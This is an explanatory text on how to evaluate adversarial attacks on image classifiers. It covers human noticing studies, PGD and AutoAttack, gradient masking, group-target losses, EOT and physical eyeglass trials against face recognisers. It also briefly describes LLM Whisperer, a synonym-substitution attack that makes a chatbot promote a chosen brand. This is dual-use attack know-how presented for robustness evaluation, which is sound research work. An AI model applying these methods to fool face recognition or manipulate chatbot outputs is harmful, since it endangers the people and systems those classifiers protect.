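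People gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make a pattern look more natural by steering people's gaze away from it. The correlation doesn't establish that this would work, since an odd-looking car may attract more attention. DAS, an attack designed to escape human attention, produced no distinctive pattern of gaze.

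### Predicting ratings and automated judges

Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the picture alone, using the gaze recordings to teach it where people look. The table compares the network's predictions with people's average ratings.

| Measure and test | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor, new simulated pictures | 0.75 | 0.77 |
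| Trained predictor, versions of the car left out of training | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Trained predictor, 504 real photographs | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| SSIM, simulated pictures | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| LPIPS, simulated pictures | 0.11 | 0.14 |

A linear correlation of 0.77 means that the predictions account for about 59% of the variation in ratings. The share is about 22% for the real photographs, which were taken in three places in the laboratory and show a toy car with paper patterns stuck to it. An evaluator will usually have both new attacks and real photographs, so the figures for those are the relevant ones. They are too low for the predictor to replace a study with people, but it could help to narrow down a long list of patterns beforehand.

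The ratings are noisy. Agreement between participants, measured by the intraclass correlation, was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.34 after the team removed the ratings that agreed least with the others, but removing such ratings tends to raise agreement whatever the reason they differed.

Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to judge the naturalness of physical attacks, though they consider SSIM the best fallback where their predictor can't be used. Researchers still rely on both. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) supports its claim of stealth by comparing the patched region with the original surface, and reports an SSIM of 0.9745 for its own patch and 0.9464 for a rival. The higher score means that the new patch resembles the surface more closely, but not necessarily that fewer people would notice it.

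Other researchers ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses GPT-5 to rate how natural infrared patches look on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper treats the score only as a sanity check and leaves larger-scale validation against human judgments for later.

*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) asked both models and people whether haze added to a satellite image looked artificial. The models answered yes in 19 of 37 votes (51%), as did 21 of 30 people (70%). With so few votes, the gap could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only one attacked image, so it gives no false-alarm rate for either group, and random guessing would have produced much the same result as the models' votes.

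*SeamCam* (2026) automatically scores how hard a camouflaged animal is to spot in a picture. When people chose which of two pictures had the harder animal to spot, the score matched the majority's choice about 79% of the time, compared with 53% for an older score and 50% for guessing. The score wasn't tested on attacks. The test also covered only which of two animals is harder to see, so it doesn't establish whether people would notice either one.

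A neural network used as a judge can be as vulnerable to attack as LPIPS. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary object detectors can stand in for people when measuring camouflage, although the detectors' results differed from people's at close range. If the attacker designed the pattern to defeat such a detector, the detector's failure to find the object is poor evidence that people would miss it. An evaluator who uses an automated judge should at least compare its judgments with people's on the same kind of attack, and on clean objects too.

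### Designing a study of noticing

*LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025), which tests an attack on text, is the best model for a study without priming. The attack replaces words in suggested chatbot questions with synonyms so that the chatbot mentions a chosen brand more often. The study was advertised under the neutral title "Chatbot prompting study" and divided 845 participants into 12 groups. Each participant imagined shopping for a product and saw one question and one reply, either original or altered. They spent at least ten seconds with the question before saying how clear it was and whether anything stood out. No participant saw both versions, so they couldn't find the attack by comparing them.

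The same design would work for glasses or road signs. For glasses, participants could check names against faces at a simulated entrance. One group would see people wearing attack frames, and the other would see people wearing unusual but ordinary frames. The evaluator would record whether participants stopped the wearer, then ask what stood out, mentioning attacks only at the end. The order of the questions matters. Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues asked whether the text was biased towards a brand just before asking whether anything stood out, which may have made some participants suspicious.

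Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues also used an equivalence test, which suits this purpose better than the eyeglass study's criterion of no significant difference. That criterion is easy to meet in a small study. With 20 people in each group, flag rates of 30% and 10% don't differ significantly, so an attack that people flag three times as often as an ordinary object would pass. An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a stated margin. They found equivalence in 42 of 48 comparisons, but their margin was generous. When people were asked whether anything stood out, a rate 10 percentage points higher for the attack could count as equivalent.

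An evaluator might instead count an attack as hard to notice only if people flag attacked objects at most 5 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. This test needs many participants. If each person judges one object, either attacked or ordinary, and both groups flag exactly 10%, each group needs about 200 people for the usual 90% confidence interval on the difference to stay within 5 points.

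The choice of participants also matters. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people, 17 of them with a background in computer vision, rated the realism of traffic signs out of 5. Real signs averaged 4.17, signs with the new attack's computer-generated damage 3.66, and signs attacked with laser light or shadows 2.17 and 1.66. The new attack clearly looks more realistic than the older two, but specialists may know what generated images look like, and a road worker who finds the damage realistic may replace the sign for that reason. Crowdworkers and students are also poor substitutes for guards. Guards have more practice with faces but work long shifts in which almost nothing happens, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

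The participants in that study looked at small still pictures for as long as they liked. A driver has only a few seconds, but sees the sign from changing angles as it grows larger. Having unlimited time makes an attack easier to notice, though the small size of the pictures makes it harder. It would be better to use video at a realistic size and speed, including the closest view an observer would get, because the PAN ratings suggest that oddness is harder to notice from a distance.

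Some studies ask people to compare attacks with one another, which doesn't settle whether people would notice them. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) asked participants to choose the method whose styling best matched a reference area and, in another comparison, to judge which edited vehicles looked more natural. The researchers conclude that their camouflage is stealthier than its rivals, which may be true, but even the most natural-looking vehicle in a comparison could still look odd.

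*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a study in which 121 participants judged both what a sign was and whether it looked inconspicuous. An evaluator needs both judgments. One rival attack included the word "STOP", and 68% of participants took the result for a stop sign. A classifier that also calls it a stop sign makes no error by their standard, so the image doesn't count as an adversarial example, however natural it looks.

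Finally, a study should report results for each pattern as well as for each attack method. Suppose a method produces ten patterns, and people flag nine of them half the time and the tenth 5% of the time. The average of 45.5% looks safe for the defender, but an attacker would wear the tenth pattern. Pooling causes a similar problem for the PAN predictor, whose score on versions of the car left out of training combines all seven. The correlation can be high because the predictor ranks the versions correctly, even if it can't tell which of two patterns from the same attack people would find more natural.

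## Searching for attacks strong enough to trust

After fixing the goal, the feasible set and the noticing test, the evaluator still has to find attacks. No search can try every change, so a measured success rate is only a lower limit on vulnerability. If a search fools a classifier on 45 of 100 signs, the classifier may be robust on the other 55, or the search may have been too weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

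### Projected gradient descent and Auto-PGD

A network computes a score for every label, called a logit, and returns the label with the highest one. Imagine a network that knows only four signs and gives a photograph of a 60 km/h sign these logits:

| Label | 60 km/h (correct) | 80 km/h | Stop | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The attacker tries to raise a single number called the loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Here p = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴ + e³ + e¹) = 0.66, so the loss is 0.42.

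Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · g⁽ᵏ⁾ ).

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, η is the step size, and g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the gradient of the loss, or only its sign under an L∞ limit. The projection P replaces the updated image with the nearest one within the limit. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the limit is 8/255 (about 0.03) and η is 0.02. If the gradient is positive at both of the first two steps, the pixel moves to 0.52 and then to 0.54, and the projection brings it back to 0.53. For an attacker who wears printed glasses, the projection instead restores every pixel outside the frames to its original value.

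Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes, and it tended to level off at a poor loss whichever size they used, so a large number of steps is little evidence of a strong search.

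Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size itself, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of twice the limit and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. This lets it explore the feasible set with large steps before refining the best result with small ones.

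Cross-entropy causes trouble when a network is very confident. If the correct label's logit is 200 above the others, their probabilities are about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the number format that networks usually use. The computed gradient is then zero and PGD doesn't move. Multiplying every logit by a large constant can produce this effect without changing a single label. Croce and Hein therefore use a loss in which the scale cancels, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

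DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third highest).

For the 60 km/h sign it is −(5 − 4) / (5 − 3) = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if every logit is 100 times larger. It becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest logit.

On 43 networks hardened against L∞ changes, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With the same loss, average robust accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower under Auto-PGD than under the best fixed-step version. Switching Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average from 54.0% to 48.5%.

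### Counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a form of the DLR loss aimed in turn at nine wrong labels. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. Pooling the results is legitimate because V uses the best change for each input, whichever attack found it.

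AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one of 49 networks from published defences. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table gives robust accuracy for four networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Each network is named after the first author of the paper that proposed it.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | Any of the four | Reported by designers |
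|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

An evaluator who ran only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have measured 89% robust accuracy for the Pang network, although every image can be attacked successfully. On the Xiao network, FAB had no effect and Square Attack, which uses random search, did best. Counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it gives a robust accuracy about two points lower than Square Attack's alone, because the attacks succeed on different images.

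Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, a set of attacks, as a minimum test for new defences, but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. It only makes changes within Lp limits, so someone testing stickers or malware has to assemble an equivalent set, with different losses and starting points and at least one search that doesn't use gradients.

### Gradient masking and how to detect it

The Xiao network's results suggest gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients do not help an attacker find them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. Some defences include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others transform the input at random, so each gradient is computed for a slightly different classifier. Others use a very long chain of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely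 large.

Masking often leaves traces that an evaluator can look for:

- *More steps.* An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. If it does worse, it is probably stuck.
- *Restarts and random sampling.* If new random starting points keep breaking new inputs, the search hasn't finished. Athalye and colleagues add that testing 100,000 or more random points within the limit shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
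- *Gradient-free attacks.* A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so a black-box attack shouldn't do better.
- *Looser limits.* Success should rise as the limit grows, and should reach 100% when any change at all is allowed. For printed glasses, the evaluator can enlarge the frames until they cover the whole image.

A classifier can pass all these checks and still mask its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. The most demanding check is an attack adapted to the particular defence. Suppose a defence cleans each image x with a function g, which has no usable gradient, before passing it to a network f. Because g(x) closely resembles x, the attacker can compute f(g(x)) as usual but work out the gradient as if g returned x unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many steps. Against a defence that uses randomness, the attacker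 averages the gradient over many random draws. The same method also works for varying viewing conditions.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking. The adapted attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, under the limits that each defence's designers had chosen. In four cases accuracy fell to 0%. Training on adversarial examples didn't rely on masking, and one network trained this way kept 47% accuracy.

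Some evaluations compute attacks against an undefended network and reuse them on the defended one. Carlini (2019) found in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that DEEPSEC, a system for comparing attacks and defences, tested every defence this way. Such a test shows only that an attacker who doesn't know about the defence may fail.

Adapting an attack to each defence takes work, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can do it. For each defence, a model has to produce 1,000 changed images within a stated limit. The approach that worked best was to ask the model for a program that runs a standard attack such as PGD, then have it improve the program by testing it on the defence. The benchmark reports the distribution of robust accuracy across defences, because slight damage to many defences and the collapse of a few can give the same average.

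### A loss for any label on a list

An attack with a group-based goal succeeds if the classifier outputs any label on the attacker's list. For example, the list for the 60 km/h sign might be T = {stop, no entry}. The evaluator could attack each target separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of targets, or pick one at random and miss successes on the others. Lin and colleagues designed two losses that target the whole list in one run.

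They start from the minimal-difference (MD) loss for a single target t, which comes from Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*:

MD = Σ over i ≠ t of max(0, Zᵢ + δ − Zₜ).

Z is a logit, and δ is a tiny number (10⁻¹⁵) that rules out ties. Each label adds the amount, if any, by which its logit exceeds the target's, so the loss is zero exactly when the attack has succeeded. With logits of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and ignoring δ, the loss is (5 − 3) + (4 − 3) + 0 = 3 when the target is "stop" and (5 − 1) + (4 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 9 when it is "no entry". Unlike DLR, the MD loss takes every label into account, and Auto-PGD finds more adversarial examples with it than with other common losses.

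With a list, the attacker wins when at least one target beats every label that is not on the list. Targets no longer have to beat one another, so each target's sum runs only over the labels outside T:

s(stop) = (5 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 3,

s(no entry) = (5 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 7.

The attacker needs one of these sums to reach zero. One way is to work on whichever target currently has the highest logit, since its sum is the smallest. This gives the MDMAX loss:

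MDMAX = Σ over i ∉ T of max(0, Zᵢ + δ − max over t ∈ T of Zₜ).

Here it equals 3. Another way is to multiply the sums, because a product is zero exactly when at least one factor is. The product can grow too large for the computer when the list is long, so Lin and colleagues take its logarithm, which gives the MDMUL loss:

MDMUL = Σ over t ∈ T of ln s(t) = ln 3 + ln 7 = 3.04.

MDMUL drops to minus infinity when the attack succeeds. Its gradient weights each target t by 1/s(t), so "stop" gets a weight of 1/3 and "no entry" gets 1/7. MDMAX gives "no entry" no weight until it overtakes "stop".

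Suppose a few steps later the logits are 3 for 60 km/h, 2 for 80 km/h, 4 for "stop" and 4.5 for "no entry". The network now returns "no entry" and the attack has succeeded, as both group losses show. The MD loss for "stop" is still 0.5, so this image would count as a failure in a search aimed only at "stop".

The table compares a single run of the new losses with the two simpler methods. The times are for MDMAX with the longest list in each data set, per batch of 512 signs, 64 faces or 10 ImageNet photographs. The sign and ImageNet times come from one of the tested networks.

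| Data | Targets on the list | Successes relative to trying every target | Successes relative to a random target | Time, every target | Time, MDMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3 to 7 | 0.62 to 1.04 times | 1.04 to 2.56 times | 18.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Faces with printed frames | 10 to 50 | 0.30 to 1.21 times | 1.19 to 6.22 times | 845.9 s | 15.3 s |
| ImageNet | 10 to 50 | 0.62 to 1.15 times | 7.37 to 41.53 times | 279.4 s | 5.1 s |

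Using the new losses is faster than trying every target by a factor of roughly the number of targets, and a run takes about as long as one aimed at a random target. Lin and colleagues say in their introduction that the gain over a random target is up to 15 times, but their ImageNet results show much larger gains. They describe the success rates as comparable to, or slightly lower than, those from trying every target. That is fair for most of their tests, but in the worst case with printed frames the new losses found only 30% as many successes. Relying on them there would badly understate vulnerability. It is safer to run MDMAX first and then try every target on the inputs where it fails. This loses no successes and saves most of the time on a weak classifier, though little on a robust one.

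For the bank vault, where burglars must pass for several different employees, the search must also cover which burglar should imitate which employee. Lin and colleagues ranked the pairs by their MD loss, either before any attack or after one step, and tried the most promising first. They also used success rates from earlier photographs of the same people. The best of these strategies needed 12% to 49% as many attempts as picking pairs at random on faces, and less than 10% as many on ImageNet. They measured this only on groups for which enough impersonations existed, so the figures show how quickly burglars get in, not how often. Needing fewer attempts matters if the system raises an alarm after a few failures.

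### Why constraints belong inside the search

Constraints make an attack harder to find as well as harder to achieve. Take again the printer that can produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. The non-printability score is zero at both greys and peaks between them at 0.5. Suppose a pixel sits at 0.2 and the attack would succeed if it were 0.8. Small steps towards 0.8 raise this penalty at first, so a search that follows the gradient may stay at 0.2 and report failure, even though a printable attack exists.

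Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, measured how much this matters for tabular data, where the fields must obey rules. They attacked neural networks that screen loan applications and detect botnet traffic, and compared four searches:

- PGD, which ignores the rules.
- PGD followed by a repair, in which a solver looks for a nearby record that obeys the rules.
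- C-PGD, which turns each rule into a penalty. A rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a = b becomes |a − b|. The gradient includes only the penalties that are convex, meaning that they have no separate valleys in which a search could get stuck, and a repair step handles the other rules.
- MoEvA2, an evolutionary search. It starts from copies of the original record, which obeys every rule, and selects for a wrong label, a small change and obedience to the rules all at once.

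| Search | Loans: fools the network | Loans: also obeys the rules | Botnet: fools the network | Botnet: also obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 22.03% | 9.85% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% |

Filtering PGD's results would have suggested that both networks were perfectly robust. Repairing the records didn't help, because each one either stopped fooling the network or had no valid record close enough to it. Putting the constraints inside the search isn't sufficient either, as the C-PGD row shows. On botnet traffic, C-PGD found no valid attack, although one existed for every record. MoEvA2's low success rates are open to the same doubt. Against a random forest, it succeeded on only 5.41% of botnet records, which could mean either that the forest is robust or that the search failed.

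The search should also account for whether people would notice the pattern, because filtering out noticeable patterns afterwards can understate the success rate. Suppose a search that ignores appearance finds patterns that fool a face recogniser for 90 of 100 people, and observers find 70 of those patterns suspicious. Discarding the 70 leaves a success rate of 20%. But the search kept only one pattern per person, without favouring subtle ones. If a less conspicuous pattern would also have worked for 40 of the 70 people, the true rate is at least 60%.

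Lin and colleagues' attack on graded comments combines both aims in its loss, a weighted sum of one part that favors the wrong label and another that raises a score for how hard the change is to notice. With MDMAX as the first part, the attack succeeded more often than separate attacks on every target. They attribute this to the attack fooling the network sooner, leaving its remaining steps for improving the score. *Constrained Gradient Descent* likewise includes both the wrong label and the distance limit in the loss.

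With a weighted sum, the evaluator should try several weights, because too much weight on appearance keeps the search from ever fooling the classifier and too little lets people notice the result. A computed score can't fully replace people's judgement, so a workable compromise is to use one inside the search and show the results to people. Whenever they object, the evaluator searches again with a stricter threshold instead of recording a failure straight away.

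### Success at one limit, smallest changes and full curves

PGD and Auto-PGD look for any successful change within a fixed limit, while other attacks look for the smallest successful change. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), for instance, minimises the Lp norm directly while requiring a wrong label. An evaluator can also find the smallest change by running a fixed-limit attack repeatedly with different limits. The minimal evasion cost for phishing sites also measures the smallest successful change, but uses effort instead of a norm.

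The two kinds of measurement can rank classifiers differently. Suppose the smallest successful L∞ changes for five images are 2, 3, 9, 10 and 12 steps on classifier A, and 5, 6, 7, 20 and 30 steps on classifier B.

| Measure | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 4 steps | 40% | 0% | B |
| Success rate at 8 steps | 40% | 60% | A |
| Success rate at 12 steps | 100% | 60% | B |
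| Median smallest change | 9 | 7 | A |
| Average smallest change | 7.2 | 13.6 | B |

A curve of robust accuracy against the limit contains all of this information. The area under the curve equals the average smallest change if images the classifier already gets wrong count as zero. The curve also helps expose a broken search, since robust accuracy that stays well above zero at very large limits is one sign of masking.

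### How good current attacks are

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use such curves to grade the attacks themselves. For every image they take the smallest change that any attack found, and treat the resulting curve as the best known. An attack's optimality on a classifier is then

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best known curve),

where ρ is the accuracy without attack and ε₀ is the limit at which the best known curve reaches zero. Suppose the five changes for classifier A are the best known, so ε₀ is 12 and the best area is 7.2. Another attack finds changes of 2, 5, 9 and 12 steps and fails on the remaining image, which counts as 12. Its area is 8, so its optimality is (12 − 8) / (12 − 7.2) = 83%. At a limit of eight steps both curves show a 40% success rate, and the weakness would go unnoticed.

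The team tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five networks that classify small photographs, and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. The table gives average optimality on the small photographs.

| Norm | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD in the ART library, 25.6% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | BIM in the ART library, 22.6% |
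| L∞ | Auto-PGD aimed at several targets, 97.6% | BB, 32.0% |

Auto-PGD ranks among both the best and the weakest attacks, depending on the implementation. For L1, the original code scored 90.9%, but the version in ART, a widely available library, scored about 26%. By default, ART restarts the search from five random points instead of one, and the restarts used up the computing allowance before the attack had explored smaller changes. Restarts are therefore a useful check only if the evaluator allows extra computing time for them. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% for L∞ and another library's version scored 97%, because the two used different default losses.

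Faulty implementations are an old problem. Carlini found that some implementations in DEEPSEC performed a factor of two worse than existing baselines. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that the problem now affects regulation, because the European AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems and a certificate based on a weak attack could be invalid. They advise checking an implementation before relying on it.

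No attack reached 100% on average, which supports pooling the results of several attacks. But even 100% would mean only that an attack matched the best of those tested, and still smaller changes may be enough to fool the classifier. Members of the team designed some of the top-ranked attacks, including DDN, though the benchmark is public, so others can repeat the tests.

AttackBench covers only untargeted attacks on images within Lp limits, so its rankings may not hold for attacks that use eyeglass frames, stickers or malware. An evaluator can apply the same method to those attacks by running several different searches, keeping the best result for each input and measuring how far each search falls short of it. A large shortfall shows that a search is weak, but a small one is less conclusive evidence that it is strong, because searches that work in similar ways can miss the same attacks.

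## Testing attacks in the physical world

A physical attacker has to turn the image file produced by a search into an object, then rely on someone else's camera to photograph it. Ji and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, making the object, capturing the image and attacking the classifier with it. Making the object and capturing the image both distort the pattern, so physical attacks generally need much larger changes than digital ones. An evaluator who tests only the file has not measured how the classifier responds to the photograph it would receive in a physical attack.

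### What the camera does to a pattern

Printing shifts the colours, which the non-printability score partly accounts for. Printed glasses also tilt in the image when the wearer turns, shrink when the wearer steps back, and change in brightness with the room's lighting. Sharif and colleagues warn that even slight changes in pose, expression, distance or light can greatly change the pixel values.

Distance also removes detail. An object's width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so a sign that is 80 pixels wide at 10 metres is 20 pixels wide at 40 metres. A sticker a quarter as wide as the sign shrinks from 20 pixels to 5, and any finer pattern inside it blurs into an average colour. Most systems then crop and resize the image. The eyeglass trials used two kinds of face recogniser, one taking face images of 224 × 224 pixels and the other 96 × 96, so the same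 glasses fill less than a fifth as many pixels in the smaller image.

### Expectation over transformation

Early evidence on physical attacks was mixed. Printed adversarial images could fool a network when a phone photographed the page almost straight on, but standard attacks often stopped working after a small change of viewpoint. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the viewing conditions inside the search. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the changed input x′ that maximises

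E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ].

Here t is a transformation, such as a rotation followed by dimmer light, and E is the average over transformations drawn from a chosen distribution T. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the network gives to the target label y for the transformed input. The second term penalises visible change. It measures the distance d between the changed and original inputs after the transformation, in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences, and λ sets the term's weight.

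Each iteration of the search draws a batch of transformations, applies each to the current pattern, computes the gradient of the averaged objective, and updates the pattern. For flat images, the transformations include rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. For solid objects, the input is the object's surface colouring, and each transformation t renders the object from some angle. For a fixed pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient through the rendering is easy to compute.

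In simulation, EOT textures for ten 3D models, each with 20 random targets, produced the target label in 83.4% of random poses on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across textures. Athalye and colleagues then had two objects 3D-printed in full colour and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
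|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network correctly classified unaltered prints of the same two objects, but in the simulated poses it recognised the original models only 68.8% of the time. An untargeted attack that changed nothing would therefore have had a success rate of about 31% in simulation.

EOT maximises the average logarithm of the target label's probability, which is not quite the same as maximising the share of views that produce the target label, the probability inside V. Suppose pattern A gives the target a probability of 0.6 in nine views out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth. Pattern B gives it 0.4 in every view, while a rival label gets 0.5. A succeeds in 90% of views and B in none, yet the average logarithm is −1.15 for A and −0.92 for B, so B scores higher under EOT. An evaluator should therefore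 choose the final pattern by counting the views in which it succeeds.

The choice of T also affects how noticeable the attack is. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. An evaluator who tests only head-on views can get an attack that looks subtle and succeeds often, but neither result would hold for a camera mounted in a corner. T should be based on where the system's cameras are and how people or cars move past them.

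### Choosing the object before knowing the view

A physical attacker makes one object and then has to live with it. A digital attacker who controls the image file can compute a new change for every frame. The difference lies in the order of two operations:

physical: max over a of [ average over t of success(a, t) ],

digital: average over t of [ max over a of success(a, t) ].

An attacker who can change the attack for each view can always succeed at least as often as one who must use the same attack for every view. For example, suppose an attacker has three sticker layouts for a road sign, one that works only from close up, one only from mid-range and one only from far away. If the three distances are equally common, an attacker who must pick one layout succeeds in a third of views, while one who could swap layouts as the car approached would succeed in all of them. Attacking each frame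 of a video separately and averaging the results can therefore overestimate how often a sticker would succeed. A projector falls between the two cases, because its owner could change the pattern as the car moves, but only if they can track the car.

V lets the attacker design glasses for each person, but someone who sells one design to strangers has to choose it before knowing who will wear it. Sharif and colleagues tested shared designs on image files, using the networks that recognise 143 people. They trained generators on 100 of those people and selected ten pairs of glasses from the results. For 92% of the remaining people on one network and 94% on the other, at least one of the ten pairs prevented recognition. These figures are probably a little high because the team selected the ten pairs by their success on the test images, which a real seller couldn't do in advance.

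### The eyeglass trials

Sharif and colleagues documented their physical trials unusually well. Three members of the team, two men and a woman, wore the glasses to attack four networks. The networks used two designs, VGG and OpenFace, each in one version that recognises 10 people and another that recognises 143.

For each attack, the team took 45 photographs of the wearer in 3D-printed glasses marked with green tracking dots. The dots let the software place each computed pattern correctly as the head turned. The team trained a generator network on these photographs, sampled 48 patterns from it, printed the most effective one on glossy paper with an ordinary Epson printer, and stuck it to the frames. The wearer then stood at a fixed distance from a Canon camera, in a room with a ceiling light and no outside windows, and moved their head up and down, left and right, and in a circle. The team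 ran the classifier on every third video frame, about 75 frames per attack.

When the wearers only wanted to avoid recognition, the network failed to identify them in 97% of frames on average, compared with 67% for the team's earlier attack. When they wanted to pass for a particular person, the paper reports an average success rate of 70%, compared with 31% for the earlier attack. It also reports this average as 68%, which matches the average of the twelve rates in its table. Rates for individual attacks ranged from 3% to 100%.

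The table averages over the three wearers. The digital figures come from a separate experiment with more people and count attempts in which the target's probability exceeded 0.92. The physical figures count video frames, and the last column includes only those in which the probability also passed the threshold the team had set for each network to limit false acceptances.

| Network | Digital impersonation | Physical, target has the top score | Physical, above the threshold |
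|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% | 96% | 57% |
| VGG, 143 people | 88% | 40% | 14% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 100% | 64% | 58% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 90% | 71% | 21% |

A door system that accepts the highest-scoring name would have admitted the impostor in about 68% of frames, but one that also requires the score to pass a threshold would have done so in only 37%. Digital success rates did not predict either result well. The two larger networks look almost equally vulnerable in the digital column but quite different in the next column.

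The impersonation average is higher than many attackers could expect, because the team replaced each target that failed with another random one. Most of these failures occurred because the computed glasses had too many extreme colours to print. The table lists 22 targets tried for the 12 results, and counting the ten abandoned targets as zero would lower the average from 68% to 37%. The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who needs to impersonate a specific person than to one who can pass for almost anyone on a list. The table also compares the new attack with the old one only on the final targets, which favours the new one.

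The comparison for avoiding recognition depends heavily on one wearer, who accounts for nearly all of the gap between the earlier attack's 67% and the new attack's 97%. With the earlier attack, he went unrecognised in 9% of frames on average over the four networks, and the other two wearers in 96% and 95%. The new attack raised his figure to 95% and theirs to about 99%. Without him, the two attacks would have performed almost equally well.

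In a second set of trials, the wearers kept their heads still while a lamp varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. They avoided recognition in 96% of frames and passed for the target in 61%. The search had included a model of how light changes the printed colours. Without that model, one wearer's success rate at avoiding recognition fell from 88% to 40%. The search and the trials seem to have used the same five light levels, so the trials don't show how well the glasses work in daylight or under a coloured lamp.

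Head angle also affected how often the attack worked. In a statistical model of all the frames, each degree that the wearer looked up, down or sideways multiplied the odds of fooling a VGG network by 0.94. At ten degrees the odds are a little over half their head-on value, so an attack that works 90% of the time head-on would work about 83% of the time. On the OpenFace networks, looking up or down made the attack more likely to work. The wearers' heads moved through only about 13 degrees vertically and 17 horizontally on average, so the model can't be extended to a camera high on a wall.

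The same videos also show roughly how often an attack could succeed without access to the target network. Of the frames that avoided recognition by a VGG network, 44% to 52% also fooled the OpenFace network of the same size. Only 20% to 28% of the frames that fooled an OpenFace network also fooled the matching VGG network. Reusing recorded frames takes almost no extra work, but the glasses were designed for a different network, and a determined attacker would look for a pattern that fools several.

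### Keeping some viewpoints for the test

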